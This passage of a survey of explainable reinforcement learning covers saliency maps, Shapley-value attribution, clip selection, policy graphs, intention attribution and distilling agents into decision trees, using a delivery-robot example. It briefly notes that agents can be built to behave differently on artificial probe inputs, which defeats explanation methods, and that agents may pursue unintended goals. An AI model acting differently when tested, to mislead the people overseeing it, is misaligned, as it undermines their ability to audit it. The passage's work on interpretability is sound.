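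In recorded play of Amidar, the relationship between an enemy's distance from the player and its saliency was weak and inconsistent. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlation was effectively zero, between −0.063 and 0.039. These results did not support the hypothesis that the agent had learned to watch for nearby threats, which was suggested because enemies also seemed to become more salient as they approached the player.

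Atrey and colleagues recommended using saliency maps to form hypotheses and then testing them experimentally. Their tests covered two games and one training algorithm, so they don't show how often such explanations fail in general. Huber and colleagues objected that one can't tell from a failed prediction whether the map was wrong or the person misread it. The distinction matters to anyone trying to improve the maps, but someone who relied on the explanation would be misled either way.

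### Sharing credit among features

Changing one feature at a time can miss features that duplicate each other. Suppose a robot has two obstacle sensors and stops if either detects something. If both detect an obstacle, switching off just one has no effect, so both would get a score of zero. *Shapley values* avoid this by considering every combination of features. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in game theory in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort fairly among the participants.

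Let *v(C)* be the output when only the features in the set *C* are available. If there are *n* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The sum covers every set *C* that leaves out feature *i*. The second bracket is the difference that adding *i* to *C* makes. The first bracket weights this difference by the probability that exactly the features in *C* would come before *i* if all the features were added one by one in random order.

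Most networks can't run with an input missing. The usual solution is to fill in the missing features with values from a background set of situations and average the outputs.

For the delivery robot, the background is the four possible states, which we treat as equally likely. The robot has a charged battery and faces an obstacle, and the output to explain is its choice of Detour.

- With neither feature available, the output is 1/4, because the robot takes a detour in one of the four states.
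- With only the obstacle available, it is 1/2, because the robot takes a detour in one of the two states with an obstacle.
- With only the battery available, it is also 1/2, because the robot takes a detour in one of the two states with a charged battery.
- With both available, it is 1.

Each feature contributes 1/4 if it is added first and 1/2 if it is added second, so each has a Shapley value of 3/8, the average of the two. The two values sum to 3/4, the full difference between 1/4 and 1.

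### Choice, prediction and performance

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) argued that earlier researchers had applied Shapley values to agents without working out what the results meant. Its framework, SVERL, distinguishes a feature's effects on the agent's choice of action, value predictions and performance.

One method measures an agent's performance when some of the features in one state are hidden. In that state, the agent picks actions at random, choosing each as often as it would across the situations that match what it can still observe. It observes every other state in full. The method then calculates the agent's expected return.

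The table applies this to the robot, again with an obstacle ahead and a charged battery. The example assumes that the robot's action values are accurate and that the robot doesn't return to the same state.

| Output | Neither available | Obstacle only | Battery only | Both available | Obstacle's Shapley value | Battery's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of Detour | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
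| Predicted value | 8 | 7 | 8 | 6 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Performance | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 | +1.5 | +0.5 |

The two features contribute equally to the choice, but the obstacle contributes three times as much to performance. Observing the obstacle stops the robot from going forward, which would be worth only 2. Observing the charged battery stops it from charging, a smaller mistake that would be worth 4. The obstacle also lowers the predicted value because it indicates a worse situation, even though it is useful to know about.

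Beechey and colleagues give examples where these differences matter more. An agent that plays noughts and crosses perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so it predicts the same value for every position. The Shapley values for that prediction are zero for every square, including the two that determine where it must block. In another example, an agent turns left at a junction if it sees a road sign and right if it doesn't. Both routes are equally short, so the sign explains the agent's choice but contributes nothing to its performance.

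A feature can even make performance worse. For a simulated taxi that had not yet picked up its passenger, observing the destination had a negative Shapley value. When the taxi couldn't observe the passenger's location, knowing the destination made it more likely to drive straight there.

Beechey and colleagues calculated these values exactly in small problems, such as a Minesweeper game with 16 squares and about 175,000 states. Measuring performance also requires running the altered policy in the real environment or a simulator. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) extends the theory and criticises earlier uses of SHAP for filling in missing features without considering which states the agent visits.

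### Inputs that could not occur

The choice of background can change an explanation considerably. Suppose the delivery robot never meets an obstacle when its battery is low, and the other three states are equally likely. A common version of SHAP fills in missing features from the background situations, ignoring the available features. When only the obstacle is available, it sometimes fills in a low battery and so tests the robot in a state that never occurs. For the choice of Detour, this version attributes 1/2 to the obstacle and 1/6 to the battery.

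The alternative is to fill in only values that occur together with the available features. The obstacle then gets 7/12 and the battery 1/12. In this world an obstacle guarantees a charged battery, so once the obstacle is available, the battery adds nothing.

Researchers call the version that ignores the available features *marginal* and the version that takes them into account *conditional*. The conditional approach avoids impossible inputs, but it mixes facts about the environment with facts about the agent. A feature that the network ignores can receive credit because it tends to occur with one that the network uses.

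Saliency maps have the same problem. The game would never display a half-blurred frame, and Atrey and colleagues warn that the network's response to one may not be meaningful. Developers can also manipulate these explanations by building an agent that responds differently to artificial inputs than to real ones.

*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) compared two ways of filling in missing features on a real robot arm that had learned to move a lever to a target angle. The arm's network received eight numbers: three joint angles, the opening of the gripper, the horizontal and vertical distances to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. It had four outputs, three for moving the joints and one for opening or closing the gripper.

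The joint angles largely determine where the gripper is, so they are closely tied to the distances. Kernel SHAP doesn't account for this and can combine the joint angles from one moment with the distances from another. The researchers give *Causal SHAP* an order that specifies which inputs influence which. Setting a joint angle then also changes the distances that depend on it, so the joint angle gets some of the credit for their effect.

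Remman and colleagues explained three moments from two test runs, one each when the arm was pushing, grasping and pulling the lever, and used 13 other runs as background data. Causal SHAP generally gave more credit to the joint angles and Kernel SHAP gave more to the distances. While the arm was pulling, Kernel SHAP assigned the two distances more than half of the total credit for three of the four outputs.

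The researchers considered the causal explanations closer to human intuition, since the network needs the joints' positions in order to move them. But they didn't measure fidelity, and causal SHAP's results were not always intuitive. At the moment of grasping, it gave the lever's current angle the least credit of any input, although the arm presumably needs information about the lever's position. Remman and colleagues thought that some of the angle's credit had gone to inputs earlier in the causal order. The software also required them to specify that the joint angles influence the gripper's opening, which isn't necessarily true.

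The better method probably depends on what an engineer wants to know. Kernel SHAP comes closer to showing which of the eight inputs the network responds to, which would help in judging the effect of a faulty sensor. Causal SHAP is better for explaining how the arm's posture leads to its next movement, but someone has to know the robot well enough to supply the causal order.

### The number of queries

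Perturbation methods have to run the agent many times to explain one decision. With points five pixels apart on an 80 × 80 image, the blur method needs 256 altered frames for each original frame, or more than 500,000 for a video of 2,000 frames. Huber and colleagues found that black occlusion took about 11 seconds per map when it covered one pixel at a time, and under 3 seconds with patches two pixels wide. The slowest version of LIME took over 33 seconds. These times come from an older graphics card, but it would still be difficult to explain a robot's decisions as it moves if it makes several a second.

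Exact Shapley values take much more computation because the number of combinations doubles with each extra feature. The lever arm's eight inputs have 256 combinations, the 16 squares of the small Minesweeper board have 65,536, and the 64 squares of a chessboard have more than 10¹⁹. Each combination also requires an average over the background. In practice, researchers test a random sample of combinations or treat each group of features as a single feature.

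*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reduces the computation needed by training a model to estimate Shapley values across many states, instead of starting the calculation again for each decision. However, any errors in the model carry over into the explanation.

Some newer robots act on a camera image and a written instruction. A tester could perturb either input, for example by covering a cup in the image or deleting the word "red" from the instruction. Many of these robots produce continuous movements instead of choosing from a list of actions, and Huber and colleagues note that the methods they tested would need adjusting for that. With a physical robot, the tester can also take the real cup off the table. The image then shows a scene that could really occur, but each query is slow because the tester has to set up the table and run the robot again.

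## Explaining any agent from records of its behaviour

An observer can also record what an agent does without changing its inputs. The records show situations that actually occurred, so they avoid the half-blurred frames and impossible sensor readings of perturbation methods. But nobody can watch weeks of recordings, so methods that use records have to select parts of them or condense them.

### Choosing which moments to show

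HIGHLIGHTS, which Dan Amir and Ofra Amir introduced in 2018, looks for the moments when the agent's choice matters most. It measures the importance of a state as the gap between the highest and lowest action values there:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

If the gap is small, any action would do about equally well. If it is large, a mistake would be costly. The method ranks the states that the agent visits, then makes a short clip of each top state and the steps around it. For the delivery robot, the ranking is:

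| State | Best action | Worst action | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, low battery | Charge (8) | Forward (−3) | 11 |
| Clear path, charged battery | Forward (10) | Charge (4) | 6 |
| Clear path, low battery | Charge (8) | Detour (3) | 5 |
| Obstacle, charged battery | Detour (6) | Forward (2) | 4 |

A summary of three clips would show the robot charging, driving forward and charging again. It would show no detours, even if the robot takes dozens a day. The first clip could also mislead viewers into thinking that the robot went to its charger because of an obstacle, since it shows the robot meeting one and then heading there.

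HIGHLIGHTS works with any architecture but requires access to the agent's action values. The lowest of these values may be inaccurate, because a trained agent rarely takes its worst action and so has little experience of the results.

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) cites the original HIGHLIGHTS paper among several studies in which clips of this kind helped people assess an agent. Its own experiment compares HIGHLIGHTS with an interactive system and shows in more detail where HIGHLIGHTS falls short.

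### Letting the viewer choose

In ASQ-IT, the user requests clips by choosing from drop-down menus how a clip starts, how it ends and what happens in between. Someone studying the delivery robot might ask for clips that start with a charged battery, end with the robot charging and include an obstacle on the way. The menus use *predicates*, which are true-or-false statements about a state, such as "in lane 1" or "behind another car". An expert defines them in advance. The system turns the request into a formula of temporal logic, a formal language for describing how things change over time, and searches the recordings for matching clips.

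Amitai and colleagues first tested whether people without training in logic could use the menus. After about ten minutes of instruction, 38 participants matched queries to clips or descriptions. They chose correctly about 90% of the time on four of the six questions. Most errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of", or from ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip.

The comparison of ASQ-IT with HIGHLIGHTS used a simulated car with a deliberate fault. The car drove normally until it was in the second lane and directly above another car on the screen, then tried to crash. Thirteen graduate students had to find what triggered the fault. They watched two clips, proposed explanations, and then checked their explanations with either ASQ-IT or 40 HIGHLIGHTS clips.

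| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before checking (out of 3) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score after checking (out of 3) | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| People who gave the exact trigger as their final answer | 4 | 1 |

The HIGHLIGHTS group started with better guesses and then did worse. Part of this drop comes from the scoring, which gave 2 points for listing the right trigger among several guesses but required a single final answer. The groups are also too small to show which system is better. The participants' complaints are more informative. They said the HIGHLIGHTS clips tended to show moments close to a crash and did not necessarily include the event that set it off, which can happen because the moment with the most at stake may come after the one that explains it.

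ASQ-IT avoids this problem if the user knows what to ask for. It needs only recordings and a way to compute the predicates, so it works without action values. Amitai and colleagues suggest starting with HIGHLIGHTS for a general impression and then using queries, perhaps with saliency maps added to the clips.

### Demonstrations as lessons

A teacher who knows a robot's reward function can choose demonstrations that reveal it. If a taxi robot takes two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud, a viewer can infer that the penalty for crossing the mud is at least as large as the penalty for two steps. Each demonstration rules out some beliefs about the robot's priorities, and a good sequence leaves few misunderstandings.

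Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, taught 39 people the policies of two simulated robots in this way, with practice questions between the demonstrations. One group predicted the robot's path. A second group also explained their predictions in writing. The third saw a wrong path, explained the mistake and corrected it. This technique has helped pupils remember mathematics.

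The results supported none of the study's six hypotheses. Thirty people returned about a day later for a second test. The average number of correct answers had risen in the two groups that wrote explanations and fallen in the third. Narayan interprets this as better retention, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.59), so it may be due to chance.

Of the 25 people who wrote explanations, 15 made sense of the demonstrations mainly by reasoning about drawbacks and trade-offs. They generally predicted the robots' paths better than those who copied earlier examples or restated the task. This suggests that people try to work out what a robot values. However, the lessons depended on knowing the exact reward and on the robots acting optimally for it. They would mislead people about an agent that had learned to pursue something other than what its designers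 intended.

### Finding the steps that decide the result

Some methods find the important steps using the final reward instead of the agent's own estimates. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) divides these methods into those that analyse recorded runs and those that interact with the agent.

EDGE (2021) belongs to the first group. It collects many runs and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model, to relate the states in each run to its reward. This gives a global explanation of which steps tend to matter. AIRS, a later method, uses a neural network to estimate how much each step contributed to the result of a single run.

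A state can predict a bad result without having caused it. If the delivery robot's parcels are late whenever its battery runs low, a model of this kind may mark the low-battery steps as decisive, even though a series of detours an hour earlier caused the delay.

StateMask (2023) finds an agent's critical steps by interfering with its actions. It trains a second network to choose when to "blind" the agent by replacing its action with a random one. This network learns to do so with as little harm to the agent's performance as possible, so the steps it leaves alone are the critical ones.

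We can calculate how much reward the delivery robot would lose on average by taking a random action, if its action values are accurate and it acts normally afterwards. The loss is 5.7 with an obstacle and a low battery, 3 with a clear path and a charged battery, 2.7 with a clear path and a low battery, and 2 with an obstacle and a charged battery. HIGHLIGHTS ranks these states in the same order. HIGHLIGHTS and StateMask could give different rankings for an agent with inaccurate action values, since StateMask relies on the rewards the agent actually receives. But StateMask's user must be able to override the agent's actions many times, which usually requires a simulator.

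Researchers check both methods by removing the steps an explanation marks as critical and measuring how far the agent's performance falls. They can also remove the other steps, which should make little difference. If "removing" a step means acting at random, this check closely resembles StateMask's training and so favours it. Cheng and colleagues also report that StateMask's developers showed people recorded games with a coloured bar marking the importance of each moment, and used a questionnaire to find out whether this helped them understand the agent.

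### Removing a type of behaviour

A single step may reveal too little about a walking robot, because its gait is only visible over many steps. *TREX* divides recorded runs into overlapping segments of 20 steps and groups similar segments together. It then trains one copy of the agent on all the segments and further copies that each leave out one group. Any difference in performance between the full copy and one of the others indicates what the omitted behaviour contributed.

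One test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that earns separate scores for speed and for saving energy. With both goals weighted equally, leaving out one group of segments raised the speed score by 34% and lowered the energy score by 15%. Video of that group showed small, slow hops. Leaving out a group with longer strides had the opposite effect, so the score changes were consistent with the movements in the video.

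The method compares imperfect copies of the agent. Even the copy trained on all the data scored about 10% lower for speed than the original agent. The effects of 34% and 15% are probably large enough to be meaningful, but when speed had three times the weight of energy, no group changed either score by more than 5%. The method also needs a new training run for every group.

### Policy graphs

Clips and rankings leave the viewer to put the agent's behaviour into words. A *policy graph* answers questions about it directly. The approach goes back to work by Hayes and Shah in 2017, and has three steps:

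1. Choose predicates that people understand, and use them to describe every recorded state.
2. Count how often the agent took each action in each described state, and which state followed.
3. Turn the counts into probabilities. The states are the points of the graph, and the transitions are the arrows between them.

Suppose a day's log of the delivery robot contains 100 decisions:

| Obstacle ahead | Battery low | Times recorded | Action |
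|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60 | Forward |
| Yes | No | 25 | Detour |
| No | Yes | 15 | Charge |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | – |

The method answers "When do you charge?" by searching for a short description that fits the states in which the robot charges and excludes the others, in this case "when the battery is low". It answers "Why aren't you taking a detour?" on a clear street by finding the most similar state in which the robot does take one and reporting the difference, which is that the current street has no obstacle.

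The second answer compares situations and does not show what would have happened if the robot had taken the detour. *Intention-aware policy graphs* acknowledges that such questions need a causal model and that the graph has little information about actions the agent rarely takes.

The answers also depend on the predicates. Without "battery low", the graph would show the robot going forward on 80% of clear streets and charging on the other 20%, apparently at random. But each extra predicate can double the number of possible states, which leaves fewer records per state.

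*Intention-aware policy graphs* tests this trade-off in Overcooked, a game in which two agents share a kitchen and deliver soup. For each of four sets of predicates, it builds a graph and a simple agent that follows the graph's probabilities. In one kitchen, where the original pair averaged 251 points, the simplest graph changed the score by about 61 points and the most detailed by 7. In another kitchen, the simplest graph changed the score by 108 points, which was the original pair's entire score. Adding a predicate for what the partner was holding did not help, but adding one for the partner's direction almost eliminated the difference.

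Amitai and colleagues object that Hayes and Shah's version of these graphs relied on programmers' annotations and therefore needed access to the agent's code. The 2024 version needs only observed states and actions.

### Attributing intentions

Ask a cook why she is boiling water and she will probably mention the pasta, not the state of the hob. *Intention-aware policy graphs* extends the graph to give answers of this kind. The observer first proposes a *desire*, meaning an action that the agent supposedly wants to take in certain states. The agent's *intention* in any state is then the probability, according to the graph, that it will go on to fulfil the desire:

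I(s) = Σ P(path) × P(desired action | end of path)

The sum covers every path from *s* to a state in which the agent could fulfil the desire. The observer sets a *commitment threshold* and ignores any intention below it.

Suppose an observer proposes that the delivery robot wants to hand over its parcel. In the logs, the robot reaches the customer's street on 90% of trips, gets from there to the door on 80% of those trips, and always hands over the parcel once there.

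| Situation | Share of recorded time | Intention to deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Loading at the depot | 30% | 0.72 |
| On the customer's street | 50% | 0.80 |
| At the door | 10% | 1.00 |
| Returning after giving up | 10% | 0 |

*Interpretability* is the share of time in which the agent has an intention above the threshold. *Reliability* is the average strength of the intention during that time. With a threshold of 0.75, the robot's behaviour is interpretable 60% of the time with a reliability of 0.83. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 raises interpretability to 90% but reduces reliability to 0.80.

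For Overcooked, the researchers proposed the desires to start cooking, continue cooking and serve soup. With a threshold of 0.5, one agent had an intention 77% of the time, with a reliability of 91%. In another kitchen, agents that specialised in serving soup had an intention only about 15% of the time.

Explanations of single actions can be weak. In one state, the graph assigned an agent an intention of 0.82 to serve soup. The explanation for the next action was a 99% chance that it would increase this value, but the expected increase was only 0.01.

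The measures are good at rejecting a proposed desire. One agent never served soup when it had the chance, so the graph showed that it had no desire to serve soup in that kitchen. Confirming a desire is much harder. The delivery robot's network receives only *o* and *b*, so nothing in it represents a parcel or a door. An observer who says "It intends to deliver the parcel" is describing, in the observer's own terms, where the robot's behaviour usually leads.

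High scores can support a false attribution. Suppose someone proposes that the robot wants to run down its battery. Both measures would be high because it does so on nearly every trip. Yet on a clear street, the robot estimates that its best action is worth 10 with a charged battery and only 8 with a low one, so it rates a low battery as a disadvantage. The graph doesn't show whether an outcome is a goal or a predictable side effect. A tester could check by offering the robot two equally quick routes and seeing whether it chooses the one that uses more power. Developers can also have an agent record its expected outcomes during training, but an outside observer cannot.

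Reliability is also limited because it comes from the graph's own probabilities. If one description covers several situations that the agent treats differently, the graph may join the start of one journey to the end of another and predict a path the agent never takes. Comparing the predicted intentions with new recordings would reveal such errors.

### Situations missing from the records

The fourth row of the delivery robot's log is empty, yet the answer "when the battery is low" also covers that state. The answer happens to be right, but as with the council's recordings, the log can't confirm it, because the log would also fit a robot that takes a detour in that state.

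*Intention-aware policy graphs* built a graph from 1,500 recorded games of Overcooked. In a later game, an agent reached a state that had never occurred in those recordings. It was standing by the serving area holding soup, with an onion on the counter in front of it. It alternated between trying to interact with the onion and turning away, and never served the soup. The graph identified the failure, but the researchers had to guess at the cause. They suspected that the agent had learned to keep the counter clear and had never met an onion there while holding soup.

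Cheng and colleagues note that EDGE and other methods that rely on recorded runs struggle to measure the importance of unseen states. In ASQ-IT, a search with no results might mean either that the agent never behaves that way or that the right circumstances never arose. One participant in the debugging study tried to use a query to test whether the car would fail, and the experimenter had to explain that the system could only find matching clips.

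A simulator can fill some of these gaps. *SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) describes SPOT, which builds a tree of possible futures from the agent's current state. It samples 100 actions from the policy, simulates the result of each different action, and repeats this from every new state to a depth of three decisions. It then compares the agent's most likely path with the main alternative and advises a human operator to trust the agent, watch it or intervene.

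In one test of SPOT, an agent controlled a simulated traffic light while a stationary car blocked a lane beyond the reach of the sensors. SHAP could explain only the agent's response to sensor readings that looked normal. SPOT advised the operator to intervene, because a different signal phase led to less waiting in the simulated future.

This is a single scenario without a user study, and it isn't clear that the blockage caused the warning. The advice came ten simulated seconds after the car stopped, and three decisions cover only another fifteen seconds. Gozlan and Goldman could check this by building the tree at the same moment in a run without the accident. The method would also be harder to use in a real control room, because the simulator would predict the effects of the blocked lane only if someone had already added the stationary car to it.

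## Copying an agent into a readable model

Someone who can query an agent can find out what it does in situations its records don't cover. With enough responses, they can train a surrogate, such as a small decision tree, to imitate the agent. The quality of the surrogate depends heavily on which situations they choose to query.

### Why plain imitation fails

The simplest approach, *behavioural cloning*, records the original agent (the *teacher*) and trains the copy to predict the teacher's action in each recorded state. This treats imitation as ordinary classification, even though the copy's own actions determine which states it meets next. A small mistake can take the copy to a state that the teacher never visited. The training data contain no example of how to recover from there, so another mistake becomes more likely, a problem known as *compounding error*.

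Suppose a copy of the delivery robot steers wrongly in 1% of its decisions, and a journey takes 100 decisions. If the mistakes are independent, 63% of journeys will contain at least one. A single mistake could ruin the rest of the journey if the teacher always stayed in the middle of the pavement, because the copy would have no examples of getting back from the kerb.

How much errors in the copy matter depends on the task. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) copies agents for two standard control problems. In one, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and small errors build up quickly until the pole falls. In the other, a car must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to leave a valley. Errors matter less there, and plain imitation produced a simple policy that did about as well as the original agent.

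DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, deals with compounding error by letting the copy control the agent while the teacher labels each state with the action it would have taken. DAgger then adds these labels to the earlier data, retrains the copy and repeats the process. For example, if the copy drifts towards the kerb when driving, its next round of training will include examples of how to steer away from it.

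### VIPER

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, adapted DAgger to decision trees. They wanted controllers whose safety they could prove mathematically, which is much easier with a tree than with a neural network. Their method, VIPER, has five steps:

1. Run the teacher and record the states it visits and the actions it takes.
2. Give each recorded state a weight, V(s) − min Q(s, a). V(s) is the return the teacher expects from following its own policy, and the minimum is the value of the worst available action.
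3. Draw a training set from the records, favouring states with higher weights, and fit a decision tree to it.
4. Run the tree, have the teacher label the states that the tree visits, and add them to the records.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds, then keep the best of the trees.

If the teacher always takes its highest-valued action, the weight equals the importance score in HIGHLIGHTS. A small tree can't match the teacher everywhere, so the weights favor accuracy in states where a mistake could lose the most reward. For teachers without action values, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability the teacher gives each action.

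Bastani and colleagues use an example resembling a long corridor to show why simple accuracy can mislead. The teacher walks left and turns off just before the end to collect a reward. A slightly smaller reward lies at the right-hand end. A copy that always goes left disagrees with the teacher only at the turning but earns nothing, while one that always goes right earns nearly the full reward despite disagreeing almost everywhere.

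### The performance bound

The loss from the copy's action in a state is V(s) − Q(s, π(s)), where π(s) is the action the copy chooses. The average loss over the states the copy visits, multiplied by the number of steps *T*, equals the difference in total reward between teacher and copy. VIPER's weight is an upper limit on this loss because it is calculated as if the copy chose the worst action whenever it disagreed with the teacher.

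Bastani and colleagues use this limit to prove a guarantee. If *J* is the expected total cost of a policy (its expected total reward with the sign reversed), then:

J(copy) ≤ J(teacher) + Tε + Õ(1)

Here ε is the lowest average weighted loss that any model of the chosen kind can achieve on the states collected over all the rounds. The last term stays roughly constant as *T* grows. Given enough rounds, at least one of the copies will very probably fall short of the teacher by no more than the number of steps times ε, plus the last term.

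The equivalent bound for DAgger contains *uTε*, where *u* is the most reward the agent can lose through one mistake. If a mistake makes the pole fall, the agent loses all the reward it could have earned afterwards, so *u* can grow with *T* and the bound can grow with *T*². Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that their own ε includes something like *u*. Their bound is better only if the copy is accurate in the critical states.

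The proof applies to Q-DAgger, a more general version of VIPER, and requires a mathematical property (a convex loss) that decision trees lack. It therefore doesn't cover VIPER itself, whose tree-fitting step is a heuristic. The bound also concerns only reward, so a copy could satisfy it while often acting differently from the teacher, as the copy that always goes right does in the corridor.

### A tree with one split

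Suppose the delivery robot visits its four states equally often, and we allow the tree only one split. The weights are 6 for a clear path with a charged battery, 4 for an obstacle with a charged battery, 5 for a clear path with a low battery, and 11 for an obstacle with a low battery.

If the tree splits on the obstacle, it has to disagree with the teacher in states whose weights total at least 9, compared with only 4 if it splits on the battery. The tree therefore splits on the battery, charging when it is low and going forward otherwise. It agrees with the teacher in three of the four states, but in the fourth it drives toward the obstacle.

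The true costs suggest a different choice for the charged-battery branch:

| Action when the battery is charged | Cost on a clear path | Cost at an obstacle | Total cost | Total weight of disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Detour | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Charge | 6 | 2 | 8 | 10 |

On a clear path, Forward is worth 10 and Detour 7, so an unnecessary detour loses only 3 in value. VIPER gives this disagreement a weight of 6, the value lost by charging unnecessarily, even though the tree would detour, not charge. VIPER therefore chooses Forward, the worse option overall.

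Later rounds might correct this. If the tree kept the robot stuck in front of obstacles, more records of that state would accumulate. Once they outnumbered the records of a clear path with a charged battery by more than three to two, the branch would switch to Detour. Allowing a second split would be more reliable, since the tree could then reproduce the robot's whole policy.

### What a tree makes it possible to prove

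Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on four tasks:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Toy Pong, with a wall instead of an opponent | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole while moving right) | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated runner) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The scores for the first three tasks are the highest possible. On cart-pole, a method that trains a tree without imitating a teacher averaged only 104 after 200,000 practice runs.

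In Atari Pong, the teacher worked from pixels, but the tree received symbolic inputs, such as the position and speed of the ball and paddle. A readable tree for a camera-based robot would also need another system to turn images into quantities like these, and the tree would not explain that system's mistakes.

The weights made the Pong trees much smaller. For a perfect score, DAgger needed 7,967 nodes and VIPER needed 769. For a score of 0, a draw, DAgger needed 127 and VIPER needed 31. But few people could remember a tree of 769 nodes, and the half-cheetah tree is readable only in the sense that someone could follow one path through it.

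A computer can check a large tree more easily than a person can read it. For five random states in Pong, the researchers calculated how far the inputs could change before the tree chose a different action. This took under three seconds per state. They also trained a neural network on the symbolic inputs and tested it on the same states with Reluplex, a tool for verifying networks. Reluplex took 12 to 649 seconds for four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

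For toy Pong, they tried to prove that the tree would never lose. They knew the game's exact rules, so they could write the ball's movement and the tree's decisions as one set of logical conditions. If a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen always returns there safely, the same argument applies to every later bounce. They then used Z3, an automatic solver, to search for a starting position that broke this pattern.

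Z3 found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it, although the tree had played perfectly in tests. The researchers fixed this by adding a node to the tree that chose a safer action and, separately, by making the paddle slightly longer. With either change, Z3 proved that the tree never loses, provided the ball keeps a minimum vertical speed. Each check took less than five seconds.

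The original network did not lose from that position. Copying had introduced the fault, which made the tree risky to use but did not affect the network. Bastani and colleagues note that the network might have other faults that nobody has found.

The proof for cart-pole is more limited because it covers only the first ten steps and relies on a linear approximation of the physics. The researchers also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the cart and pole would settle at a target position. In a version of the task where the cart did not have to move right, neither the network nor its tree was stable, despite their perfect scores, because the reward only required the pole to stay up. A faithful copy usually inherits its teacher's faults, and verification can reveal those faults but not remove them. The researchers therefore had to copy a different teacher, a conventional controller with stability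 guarantees, and could then verify stability for a small region around the target.

### Copying from fixed recordings

DAgger and VIPER need to consult the teacher throughout training, which isn't always possible. EXPLAIN, proposed by Dispoto and colleagues, needs only one set of recordings, but these must include the value the teacher assigns to every available action in each state. A council with only ordinary logs of a delivery robot's movements couldn't use it, because those logs lack these values.

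The copy in EXPLAIN is a linear policy. It scores each action by multiplying the inputs by fixed weights and adding the results, then turns the scores into probabilities. Training aims both to match the teacher's probabilities and to favour actions with a high advantage (action value minus state value).

The advantage measures how much the copy's actual action reduces the expected return, rather than how much the worst possible action would. If we applied it to the one-split tree, Detour would rank above Forward, with a total advantage of −3 compared with −4.

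Dispoto and colleagues tested EXPLAIN on a pole-balancing task with 100 actions, many of which had the same effect. A copy that only matched the teacher's action probabilities performed almost as well as the teacher. Adding the advantage raised the average score and made the results more consistent, probably because the copy no longer had to distinguish between equally good actions.

EXPLAIN doesn't add examples of how to recover from the copy's own mistakes. Its theoretical guarantee allows for this with a penalty for differences between the copy's policy and the teacher's. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty is 495,000 times the square of the largest difference, while the highest possible return is 100 if no reward exceeds 1. The guarantee is therefore of little use unless the copy matches the teacher almost perfectly in every state.

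In another experiment, the teacher traded a financial asset using prices, volumes and other information. The copy learned the simple rule of buying when traders were offering to buy more at the best price than others were offering to sell, and selling when the reverse was true. Dispoto and colleagues simulated trading without transaction costs and considered the copy's profits satisfactory compared with the teacher's.

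They present this rule as an insight into the teacher's behaviour, but a separate measure showed that most of the inputs mattered to the teacher. The linear copy may have found the simplest profitable part of a more complicated strategy. Testing whether the teacher follows the rule would require comparing the two policies' actions directly, especially when the rule and the other inputs favour different actions.

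### Copying a team

Copying agents that work together creates another problem. Suppose two delivery robots meet in a narrow passage, and their networks have learned that the first should wait while the second goes through. If the second robot's tree is too small to capture this, the second robot may wait too. If the first robot's tree was trained alongside the second robot's original network, its training would never have included a case where both robots wait.

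*MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of extending VIPER to teams. IVIPER trains one decision tree at a time while the other agents keep their networks. This works well for copying a single agent or a group that doesn't need to coordinate. MAVIPER trains the trees together, adding one level to each in turn. Before adding a level, it predicts what the finished trees would do in each recorded situation. It discards situations where too few of them would act correctly, because there is little benefit in teaching an agent its part of a joint action if its partners won't do theirs.

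The researchers limited the trees to six levels of splits, so each tree had at most 64 possible endings. In three simulated environments, both methods generally did better than two simpler ways of training trees, and MAVIPER's agents coordinated better than IVIPER's. In one environment, two defenders had to spread out and cover two targets so that an opponent couldn't tell which was real.

MAVIPER is designed to produce trees that work well together. It is less suitable for explaining the original team, because the situations it discards may include some where the networks coordinated in ways the trees could not copy.

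### Copying into a program

Decision trees usually test one input at a time, which makes some simple rules hard to express. Suppose a delivery robot should charge whenever its remaining range is shorter than the distance to its destination. A program can compare the two numbers in one line, but such a tree can only compare each number with a fixed cut-off. It needs a long series of splits, such as "if the distance is over 1 km, is the range under 1 km?", to approximate the rule. The trading rule has the same form, since it compares two volumes.

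Some of the surrogates that Saulières reviews are graphs, a few of which come from the memory of recurrent networks. Others are programs, such as those of PIRL and of a 2024 system by Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues. Good programs are hard to find because there are so many possible ones, and most can't be improved by the small numerical adjustments that train a neural network. A teacher makes the search easier because a candidate program can be scored by comparing its actions with the teacher's before it is tested in the full task.

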